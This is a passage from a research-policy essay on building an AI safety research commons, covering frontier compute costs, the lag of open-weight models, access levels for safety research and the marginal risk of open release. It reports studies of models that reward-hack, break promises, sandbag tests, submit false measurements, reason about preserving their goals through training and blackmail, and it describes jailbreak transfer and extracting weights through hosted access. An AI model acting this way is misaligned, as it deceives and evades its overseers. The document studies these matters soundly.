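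## Whether a shared infrastructure can keep close enough to the leading companies

Even a commons that its users govern well will be of limited use if its models are so weak that its findings don't apply to the systems people rely on or fear. Dial expects a model's research value to decline only gradually as it falls further behind the leading models, so the size of the gap matters. Open-weight models are a few months behind, but most come from companies that could stop publishing them. The fully open models that a commons would build for itself are much further behind.

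### What the frontier costs

Leading companies rarely publish the cost of a training run, but outsiders can estimate it from the number of arithmetic operations involved. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (January 2026), 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025). It calls the last two figures speculative. An Nvidia H100 chip, working at 40% of its peak speed, performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. If such a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the three runs would cost roughly $10 million, $115 million and $880 million.

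Those sums cover only the final run. If exploratory work took up 82% of the effort, as Ai2 estimates it can, the totals would be more than five times as high, or nearly $5 billion for Grok 4. This arithmetic is crude, but it fits Lambert's claim in *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* (Interconnects, April 2026) that the cost of training a relevant model is moving from millions of dollars to billions.

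A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights a model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. For Marin's latest model, that gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a little under half of Kimi K2.5's total and less than a twenty-fifth of GPT-5's. A project that relies on gifts can therefore approach the compute a leading Chinese laboratory used for a final training run at the start of the year, but not the compute the American companies use.

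Those companies own most of the machines. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, studied about 500 systems and found that companies' share of total computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Their data covered perhaps 10 to 20% of world capacity, so these shares are approximate. The largest system they found, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips in March 2025. Among public machines, Germany's Jupiter has 24,000 chips and Britain's Isambard-AI has about 5,400.

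The leading companies' pay may be harder to match than their chips. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, while a full professor of computer science at an American research university earns about $200,000 for a nine-month year. Paying $1.5 million each to a core team of 23, the size of Apertus's, would cost about $35 million a year, as much as NSF is giving the NAIRR's operations center over five years. Some researchers will accept less to publish freely, but a commons can't count on enough of them having experience with very large training runs.

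### How far open-weight models trail

Most researchers measure the gap between open and closed models in months, by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* applied this method to every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks, and found an average lag of four months. Epoch's estimate in October 2025 was three months.

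Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026, updated in September) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. It uses data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. Mozilla calculates that this lag lets closed models handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can.

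Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, published a tracker in December 2026 of how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, he uses one version of an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to keep old and new scores comparable, and measures the lag on the day a model's weights become public. Most open-weight models were two to six months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

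| Estimate | Period | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks, averaged over every day | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | To December 2026 | One fixed index, on release day | 2 to 6 months |

The figures differ partly because Epoch's average includes the time between open-weight releases, while Raschka measures the lag only on release day. An open-weight model is closest to the frontier on the day it comes out, and its lag then grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it. By 3 December, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

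The lag depends more on the skill tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, measured in October 2026, and about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. That estimate was for cyber skills, as Clark (2026) makes clear in *Import AI 465*, although NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presented it as a general comparison.

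Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, or accidentally train it on the questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. The private tests and the cyber results are probably the better guide for a commons intended for studying dangerous abilities, and they suggest a gap of half a year or more.

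Even that may be too low, because all these estimates compare open models with publicly available closed ones and leave out models that companies haven't released. A lag in months also doesn't measure how far ahead the best model is now. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index Raschka chose, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368.

Forecasts that the gap will soon close have a poor record. According to Mozilla, the task length of open models is doubling every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5, so open models would catch up in about eleven months if both trends continued. But Dborin's *Prediction* extended a similar trend line and concluded that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, and on that day Raschka found Kimi 31 points behind. The gap has also widened again after nearly closing. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment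 remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's earlier finding that closed models led by 8 percentage points in January 2024, by almost nothing in February 2025, and by 3.3 points in mid-2026.

Using the best open-weight models also takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3's weights fill about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. That is twice the minimum Nvidia grant under the NAIRR pilot. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, gives a headline lag of 4.4 months, but that figure is for models running on large machines owned by others, and a university group with a single server is further behind.

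### The larger gap for fully open models

None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with its data recipe, and the models that do come with one are much weaker. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* gives its top score to Olmo 3.1, Apertus and K2 Think V2, among others, but shows no current intelligence score for any of them. The most open model with an intelligence score, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, gets 14, while Claude Fable 5.1 got about 53 on an earlier version of the test. The two versions use different questions, and Nvidia makes larger models than this one, but neither fact is likely to explain most of the gap.

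Feuer put Marin's previous model 9 to 15 months behind open-weight models of similar size. If those models were themselves four months behind the closed frontier, Marin was roughly 13 to 19 months behind it. The true lag was probably longer, since the strongest open-weight models are much larger than the ones he used. Marin's new model may narrow the gap, because it is far bigger and the team trained it on far more text.

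A commons could therefore do much of its work on models downloaded from companies and stay within about six months of the frontier. It would then depend on Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba to continue publishing models.

### Lambert's consortium

Lambert doubts that companies will keep releasing open models near the frontier. In his April essay, he argues that a company with a strong model can earn more by selling access than by giving the weights away, and that the temptation to sell grows as training gets more expensive. Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu all seemed to him likely to struggle to pay for ever larger training runs. He expects many companies to publish small, specialised models, but fewer and fewer to publish models near the frontier. He also expects more businesses to build on open models and want a secure supply of them. He concludes that these businesses will eventually have to pay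 for that supply together, and that a consortium is the only stable long-term source of well-funded open models near the frontier.

Events since April have partly supported him. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* summarises a September study by the analyst firm RedMonk, which found that companies were taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons. Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and K3, and Alibaba restricted commercial use of its largest model. But Moonshot published K3 and then K3.1 Pro, both closer to the frontier on release day than DeepSeek's R1 had been, and Amazon published Ergo. RedMonk also lists reasons to publish that don't require a model to make money. Nvidia sells more chips, Alibaba and Google draw customers to their clouds, and China backs its open-weight developers with a state fund of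 about $8 billion.

Lambert suggests that members might each pay a tenth or a fiftieth of the cost. For a $2 billion run, that would be $200 million or $40 million each. In return, a member could influence decisions such as the sizes of the models, or get the models early and build tools around them. But once the consortium publishes the weights, every other company can use them for free, so a firm deciding whether to join has to consider what it would lose by staying out.

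If one of fifty members left and the others covered its share, each would pay about $800,000 more and the run would go ahead. The firm that left would save $40 million and lose only early access and one vote in fifty. With ten members, a departure would add $22 million to every other bill and might end the project, so a firm that really needed the model would have a reason to stay. But few firms can find $200 million for something they will then give away. Recruiting more members makes each share more affordable, but it also makes the project less dependent on each member.

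A contract that binds nobody until enough firms have signed, like the one Brundage proposes for his coalition, would protect the early signers from paying alone, but other firms could still wait for enough others to sign. The consortium could require the signatures of ten named firms, so that each knew its refusal would end the project, though any of them could then hold out for better terms. Or it could give members exclusive use of each model for six months. That would make membership worth more, but it would turn a four-month lag into a ten-month one for the public. The firms would also have to pay again for new models, because a model released this year will be well behind by next year.

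Governments differ because they routinely pay for things that others can use without paying. This is an argument for the public institutions described earlier, although governments also wait for one another to pay first.

Lambert's own instinct is that a consortium would fail, because training a good model requires a tight focus on one set of needs and a consortium has to satisfy many. He still thinks demand will make one inevitable. He has since gained a personal interest in the question, because he now runs Trillium Labs, which needs someone to pay for open models.

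### What donors decide

For now, the closest thing to Lambert's consortium is Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition. Nvidia announced that it would develop the first base model with the French company Mistral and train it on Nvidia's cloud service. Other members would supply data, tests and expertise for the later stages. Nvidia would share the model openly and build its own Nemotron 4 family on it. The other members can improve the model, but Nvidia supplies the compute and, with Mistral, makes the early choices that are most expensive to reverse.

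Lambert describes the coalition as an attempt to start a consortium inside one wealthy company, and he sees reasons Nvidia might lose interest. Nemotron could become so good that it competes with Nvidia's biggest customers. Those customers could design their own chips and cut into the profits that pay for the work. Or Nvidia could keep its best model and the chips for itself.

On 12 November 2026, Huang resigned over a personal scandal unconnected with open models. Engadget's *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO* reports that the finance chief, Colette Kress, is running the company until the board finds a successor, and that the board expects customer commitments and the product roadmap to continue. However, a product roadmap does not commit Nvidia to giving models away. Huang had lobbied to protect access to open-source AI, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia live updates* (2026), and in July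 he published the industry letter against restricting open models. Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026) warns that his exit could disrupt the many AI firms that Nvidia helps to finance.

Nvidia still has a commercial reason to support open models, because people need chips to run them. The coalition may well survive, but a new chief executive could shrink it without breaking any published commitment. Marin relied on the Huangs' foundation rather than on the company. It had finished its main training run a week before the resignation, but its next run will need a donor again.

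The largest recent pledge went to the Genesis Mission. On 8 October 2026 the White House announced that 11 companies had promised its consortium $2.4 billion in AI tools and credits for computing time (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia promised $1 billion, the rival chipmaker AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. For comparison, the Department of Energy's grant competition for Genesis research teams was worth $293 million.

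Credits are worth less to a laboratory than the same sum in cash, because they can't pay an engineer's salary or buy a machine the laboratory will still have in four years. The donor usually values them at a price it chooses and can supply them from spare capacity, so a pledge of $1 billion may cost the donor much less. Credits also tie the work to the donor's products. A group that receives time on one company's chips writes its software for those chips, and a group that receives credits for a closed model gets the model's answers but not its weights. The terms of the main closed models forbid customers to use the models to build competitors, which would rule out much of what a commons might want to do.

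Donors may gain a say in the research. Large teams applying for Genesis grants had to include a private partner, and companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofits among the first 278 awards. Donors to the NAIRR pilot already have such a say through its matching committee. A donor that gives chips or money outright keeps few of these powers, but it can still decline to give again. A commons could limit donors' influence by spreading its requests over several donors and asking for multi-year cash commitments.

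### Whether scarcity helps

Konwinski replies that a commons need not copy the companies, because scarcity will push it towards different research. The Chinese laboratories are the best evidence for this. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* attributes their emphasis on efficiency partly to American limits on chip exports. In July 2026 an average test task cost $0.04 on DeepSeek's most capable system, $0.95 on Kimi K3 and $2.75 on Anthropic's Fable. By Epoch's figures, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with about one-eleventh of the training compute used for GPT-5, which scored 150.

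However, Kimi K2.5 came out more than five months after GPT-5, and in that time any developer could learn from what others had published. Some of the savings also originated at wealthy companies. Much of the Chinese models' efficiency comes from the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. Google researchers had applied this design to large language models by 2017, and scarcity gave the Chinese laboratories a reason to develop it further.

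The followers also benefit from the leaders' spending in other ways. Interconnects explains that the top American companies pay enormous sums for new training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and that the followers buy them later at a steep discount. American companies also complain that Chinese developers train on the American models' answers. Moonshot's budget is large by the standards of a university group, but Lambert found on a visit that its researchers had far less compute than OpenAI's. Interconnects adds that Chinese laboratories can devote a larger share of their compute to training because they have fewer customers to serve.

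Customers may become the companies' most important advantage. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training their models continuously on feedback from users. A commons with few users would have too little feedback to do the same, however well it was designed.

Konwinski's claim is more convincing for research that does not need a frontier model. For his study of Olmo, Yuan He needed the training text more than he needed a stronger model. The deception experiment depends more on the model's capability, because researchers can't study how the ability to keep up a lie over a long task develops in a model that lacks it.

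## Whether safety research needs full access or supervised access is enough

Researchers outside the leading companies can study the strongest models only as far as those companies allow. A research commons could avoid this limit by working on models anyone can download, or it could negotiate supervised access to better ones. The choice depends on how deeply researchers need to examine a model and whether they need their own copy. These needs are separate, because a host can let visitors read a model's internal activity, retrain it and compare its checkpoints while keeping the weights on its own machines. If that is enough for safety research, the case for publishing the weights of powerful models is much weaker.

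### A ladder of access

Two papers examined what kinds of access outside researchers need. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed the kinds of access that 66 safety papers had relied on and interviewed 12 researchers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, listed the techniques auditors can use at each level of access. The first four rungs of the ladder below come from their combined lists. Neither list includes training a model from scratch.

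| Access | What a researcher can do | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Send prompts and read the answers | Shows that a failure exists |
| Reading and editing internal activity | Record the numbers a model computes as it answers, and change some of them | Shows what a model registers but leaves out of its answers, and which parts cause a behaviour |
| Further training | Retrain the model on new examples | Uncovers abilities that safety training hid, and tests repairs |
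| Checkpoints and training data | Compare saved versions and search the training material | Shows when a behaviour appeared and whether the data taught it directly |
| Training from scratch | Repeat the training with one change | Shows whether that change causes or prevents the behaviour |

Many tests require only the ability to query a model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls query access the necessary minimum for an audit and lists its advantages: it carries less risk than deeper access, auditors can easily repeat their queries, and the answers show how the system would behave in practice. But a model accepts far more prompts than anyone could try, so no set of queries can prove that a failure is absent.

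Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor may suspect that a model changes its answers when users mention their politics. Thousands of test conversations might show no difference and still miss a case where the answers change. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor can train a small program to guess from that activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the program does no better than chance, that is stronger evidence than the test conversations that the model will not adjust its answers to the user's politics.

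Access to a model's internals also helps when the model doesn't write down what it is reacting to. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of the episodes it sampled from Claude Opus 4.8's training, a monitor of the model's internal activity picked up signs that the model was aware of a grader, the program that scores its answers. Neither the prompts nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading, so someone reading only the transcripts would have missed it.

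Retraining a model can show whether it is still capable of what it refuses to do. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An auditor who sees the model refuse but cannot retrain it learns little about what a thief could do with the weights. Researchers also use retraining to develop fixes, and almost three-quarters of the alignment papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample used it.

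Without the training data and a record of the training, researchers can misread what they find. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees studied how training on human feedback changes a model's behaviour in situations the training did not cover. Without the data, the researcher could not tell whether a worrying behaviour was an unexpected side effect or something the model had copied. In another case, a researcher published work attributing a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, then heard from several credible sources that the model had not been trained that way.

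Training models from scratch gives the clearest evidence about causes. To test whether filtering dangerous material out of the training data makes a model safer, researchers have to train one model with the material and one without. Such experiments depend more on compute than on permission, and for frontier models they would cost more than a commons could afford.

None of the 19 alignment papers or 25 interpretability papers in the sample relied on an API alone. The researchers mostly used models that their own organisation had built or that they could download. Of the 15 evaluation papers, 5 used only an API. The sample dates from early 2023 and leans towards company research, because Bucknall and Trager began with papers from five laboratories and then added work that cited them. But it shows that the API access then on sale was much better suited to testing models than to explaining or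 repairing them.

### What three recent studies needed

Most of the work in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used models that any university could download. The researchers used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour on one chip, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours, and the researchers discarded any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

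For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also held when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so a university group with a few good chips and a paid account with an AI company could afford similar work. The group would need to be free to retrain the small models, but ordinary customer access would be enough for the strong model that runs the agents.

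Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related behaviour, found something unexpected in an open-weight model. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, were reading transcripts of routine tests on Zhipu's model. They noticed that it sometimes reasoned that misbehaving now could reinforce the same behaviour in later models, and took this into account in deciding what to do. Nobody had prompted it to do so, and the tests did not mention training. Apollo detected such reasoning in only one or two runs per thousand, according to an announcement that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Misaligned!*

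GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and keep those goals from being changed. The researchers found this behaviour using only tests and the model's full written reasoning, which companies often hide or summarise for closed models. They suspect that the reasoning grew out of the model's reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning, but they could not confirm this because the finished weights contain no record of how the model changed. They therefore want researchers to study such behaviour throughout training.

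Højmark and colleagues did this with OpenAI's o3. Apollo and OpenAI ran the study together on checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its developers wanted or what it thought the grader would reward. These usually look the same, so the researchers gave the model false beliefs that separated them:

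1. They generated thousands of fake memos, articles and papers about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership each preferred.
2. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on these documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while the leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.
3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise.
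4. They compared how often the two copies broke it.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint responded far more to its beliefs about the grader's preferences. The researchers instilled false beliefs through training because a capable model might recognise a statement in the prompt as a test. They also tested coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, on four checkpoints. Later checkpoints again followed the grader's preferences more, though the trend was weaker or uncertain on some tasks.

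With only the late checkpoint, an outsider could have found the 78-point difference but not that it had grown during training. The experiment therefore needed both retraining and checkpoints, which only OpenAI could provide, though OpenAI did not have to publish either. Other scientists cannot repeat the experiment on o3 unless OpenAI gives them access too. They could look for the same trend in a fully open model that comes with checkpoints from reinforcement learning, such as Instella-MoE, though it is much weaker than o3.

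### Running experiments on weights that stay put

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American service, lets researchers work inside a model without having their own copy. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using one of Meta's Llama models. Given the words "The truth is the", the model normally continues with "truth", but it continues with "lie" if a researcher increases three neurons, which are single values inside the network.

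1. The researcher downloads an outline of the model without its weights and writes a few lines of code that say which neurons to change and which results to keep.
2. Software called NNsight records these instructions as a graph, a list of operations and the points where they connect to the model, and sends it to NDIF as a small file.
3. NDIF already has the model loaded, spread over many chips if necessary. It inserts the operations into the model's own computation and runs them.
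4. NDIF sends back only the results that the researcher marked for saving. The changes apply to that run alone, so many researchers can share one copy of the model.

Researchers can use the same method to measure how parts of a model influence its output, and even to run training loops, without owning large machines. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers. About 61% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on a widely used knowledge test, although much better open-weight models were available. Publishing weights had not been enough to get researchers to study the stronger models.

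NDIF hosts only open-weight models, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could use the same approach for closed ones. Anthropic had built a remote inspection system for its own staff by 2021. Casper and colleagues call such an arrangement "de facto white-box" access. By their account, it lets researchers examine a model with every technique that full access allows, but not copy the weights. They argue for deeper access, not for publishing models, although their title is often taken as an argument for openness.

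Casper and colleagues warn that a host would still have to limit what researchers take away. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies an input *x*, a list of *d* numbers, by a table of weights *W* to produce *y* = *Wx*. Each token that passes through the layer gives a researcher one pair of *x* and *y*. After *d* tokens with independent inputs, the researcher can collect the pairs into two tables, *X* and *Y*, and calculate *W* = *YX*⁻¹. A layer with 8,000 inputs would require 8,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article. Rounding would make the recovered weights less exact, but a host still could not safely let users save everything they can see.

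NDIF could reduce the leak by calculating a summary on its own machines and returning only that. Someone would then have to judge which summaries are safe, and Casper and colleagues propose a procedure for settling disputes between developers and auditors over particular requests. They also suggest bringing researchers to the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) instead give priority to testing in *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI*, a report from the British think tank RUSI. Their first recommendation is that security concerns should not get in the way of safety-critical tests.

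Supervised access can provide nearly all the techniques that safety research needs. Most of the deception experiment described earlier could run this way, including other teams' tests of their detection methods. But the host would have to approve every follow-up study, and the people most likely to find a mistake may be sceptics the host does not want to admit.

### Whether findings on open models hold at the frontier

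Researchers who want full access have to accept weaker models. Their findings are still useful if stronger models behave the same way, and some evidence suggests they often do. Several of the most effective early attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began on open models. Researchers used an open model's internal calculations to find strings of text that defeated its safeguards, and the same strings worked on the closed models.

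Tests by the security firm Irregular show open models developing in the same way as earlier closed ones. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated cyberattacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3 came out. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws in open-source code, the model often relied on code it had memorised, as closed models had done. A problem that researchers find in an open model may therefore already exist in closed ones.

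But the strongest closed models can do things that GLM-5.3 can't. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios in a separate assessment by Irregular, though the tests were not identical. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's twelve interviewees raised the problem that some abilities appear only in larger models. One wanted to study how a model keeps track of what *x* and *y* stand for in a conversation. GPT-4 did this easily, but large open models of the time struggled, so it was unclear whether the open models' workings were worth explaining.

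The size of an effect can also vary greatly between models. Højmark and colleagues repeated their coding-style test on two open-weight models that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, it raised the shift from 2 to 15 points. The shift grew in both models, but the size of the increase in one would have been a very poor guide to the size in the other.

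Repairs have been tested less at the frontier than attacks have. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 search for repairs to an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one used about 2,400 training examples. The resulting model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, against 72% for Anthropic's released version. This is encouraging, but the agent searched for new solutions on Claude itself and could change only the training data. The experiment shows that automated search can also work on a near-frontier model, but leaves open whether repairs found on small models would work on one. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether their repairs survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that frontier models usually go through.

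Open models are good for discovering problems and developing methods, but researchers need to confirm the results on closed models before anyone relies on them for those models. A commons that did most of its work on open models would still need some supervised access to closed frontier models, though much less than if it did all its work on closed models.

### Whether researchers can publish unwelcome results

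Companies have let outside evaluators publish embarrassing findings. Apollo Research tested GPT-5 before its release. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that the model submitted false measurements to auditors, broke explicit promises, and deliberately did badly in tests to avoid losing abilities, but that it deceived less often than o3. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and, using its standard agent software, detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested that way. The o3 study, which OpenAI staff helped write, is also unflattering to the company.

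These cases show that needing a company's permission doesn't always silence researchers, but not how often it does, because outsiders never see the reports a company has stopped. Most access agreements are private, so readers usually don't know whether a company could delay a report, ask for changes or forbid publication. METR, however, disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text because METR had received sensitive information. Legal review can protect trade secrets, but the job of communications staff is to protect the company's reputation.

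Irregular and Apollo needed no such approval to publish their findings about GLM-5.3, because anyone can download it. Open weights also let outsiders check a company's methods. Smith's article *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute repeated an Anthropic experiment on the open-weight model GLM-5. Anthropic had edited a model's internal activity to make it less aware that it was being tested. In the repeat, edits based on unrelated subjects, such as where to put books, changed how often the model blackmailed someone as much as the edits meant to reduce test awareness did. The article is an AI-generated summary, so its details need caution. If it is right, a change in behaviour after an edit meant to reduce test awareness is weak evidence that the model had behaved well only because it noticed the test.

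The need for permission also influences research before there are results to publish. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees, all mainly at universities, said that access to models affected which projects they pursued. Someone who expects to need a company's help again next year may avoid a question that could embarrass it, and no publication clause can prevent that. The problem could grow. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns that company staff may get increasingly better access than outside safety researchers.

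Financial auditors face a similar conflict, because the companies they examine also pay them. Casper and colleagues point out that American law sets rules for auditors' independence and that public bodies enforce them. AI evaluators mostly rely on the terms they can negotiate. Casper and colleagues want every audit report to state what access the auditors had, so that readers can judge the result. The report could also state who was allowed to change or block it. A company would still have good reason to withhold some details, such as working instructions for an attack, but it should not be the only judge of whether a finding is dangerous or merely embarrassing.

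## How much harm open release adds

Anyone can study or misuse an open-weight model without asking permission. But attackers also have the internet, ordinary software and other AI models, so they would do some of the same harm if a given model had stayed closed. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. A commons can publish its models freely if this risk is small, but the case for entrusted access becomes much stronger if it is large.

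### A method for estimating marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapts a six-step method from computer security and applies it to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, search for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter photographs of acquaintances or celebrities |
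| 2. Risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated search tools | Photo editors and face-swapping tools already exist; one bot made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and the same search tools | Platforms can remove images, but the software has spread widely |
| 4. What open models add | No known successful use by early 2024 | Users can tune a model to one person's likeness, and non-experts can then use it; victims have already suffered harm |
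| 5. Ease of new defences | Good, since models also help defenders | Poor, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models that are already out |

They judged the marginal risk low in the first case and considerable in the second. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six studies may be right about the dangers, but on their own they don't show that open models make the dangers worse.

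A developer could complete every step of Kapoor and colleagues' method and still not know whether to publish a model. The researchers acknowledge that the method does not weigh risks against benefits or account for the downsides of keeping a model closed, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

The result also depends on what the analyst compares the model with. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Forkast reported that K3 scored 32% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, against 24% for the previous open-weight leader. The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76% and that K3's safeguards did not block attack work. Earlier open-weight models are the more relevant comparison for attackers whom the closed companies would refuse or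 ban, while closed models are more relevant for attackers who can get around those companies' safeguards.

### What has changed since 2024

Attackers now use open models. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the attackers combined software meant for authorised security testing with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. Some of the attackers broke into systems or put services out of action.

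Attackers mostly used old methods, exploiting weak passwords and other problems that organisations had neglected for years, and AI made the work faster, cheaper and more persistent, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. NCSC analysts had predicted a similar pattern in an earlier assessment of the period to 2027, with more intrusions but no new kinds of attack. The centre has also observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining open models instead of building their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

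This is good evidence of misuse but weaker evidence of marginal risk, because without open models some of these attackers would presumably have bought resold access. Without a count of how many attackers used each, nobody can tell how many fewer attacks there would have been. A company can at least close a resold account once it notices the abuse.

The assumption that defenders will have better tools has also become less certain. In June 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute warned that open models could soon match the hacking skills of restricted models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. If open models catch up, vetted defenders will lose the head start they get from access to restricted ones.

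Developers can also underestimate the risk by judging one release at a time. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that small increases can compound. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 10% over the one before, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the total risk ends up about 2.6 times its starting level. Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Zhipu, which publishes open-weight models itself. Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, and to test the most dangerous version a skilled team could make from the weights, since attackers can modify a released model.

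### From 20 users to 10,000

Suppose that each of *n* users independently has a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of causing a disaster with a model. The chance that none of them does is 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Users | Chance of at least one disaster | Average number of disasters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

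Entrusted access looks better than open release on these numbers, and vetting may help further by lowering each user's chance of causing harm. If vetting cuts that chance to 0.01%, a key holder can admit 200 vetted people for the same 2% risk that 20 unvetted people would pose.

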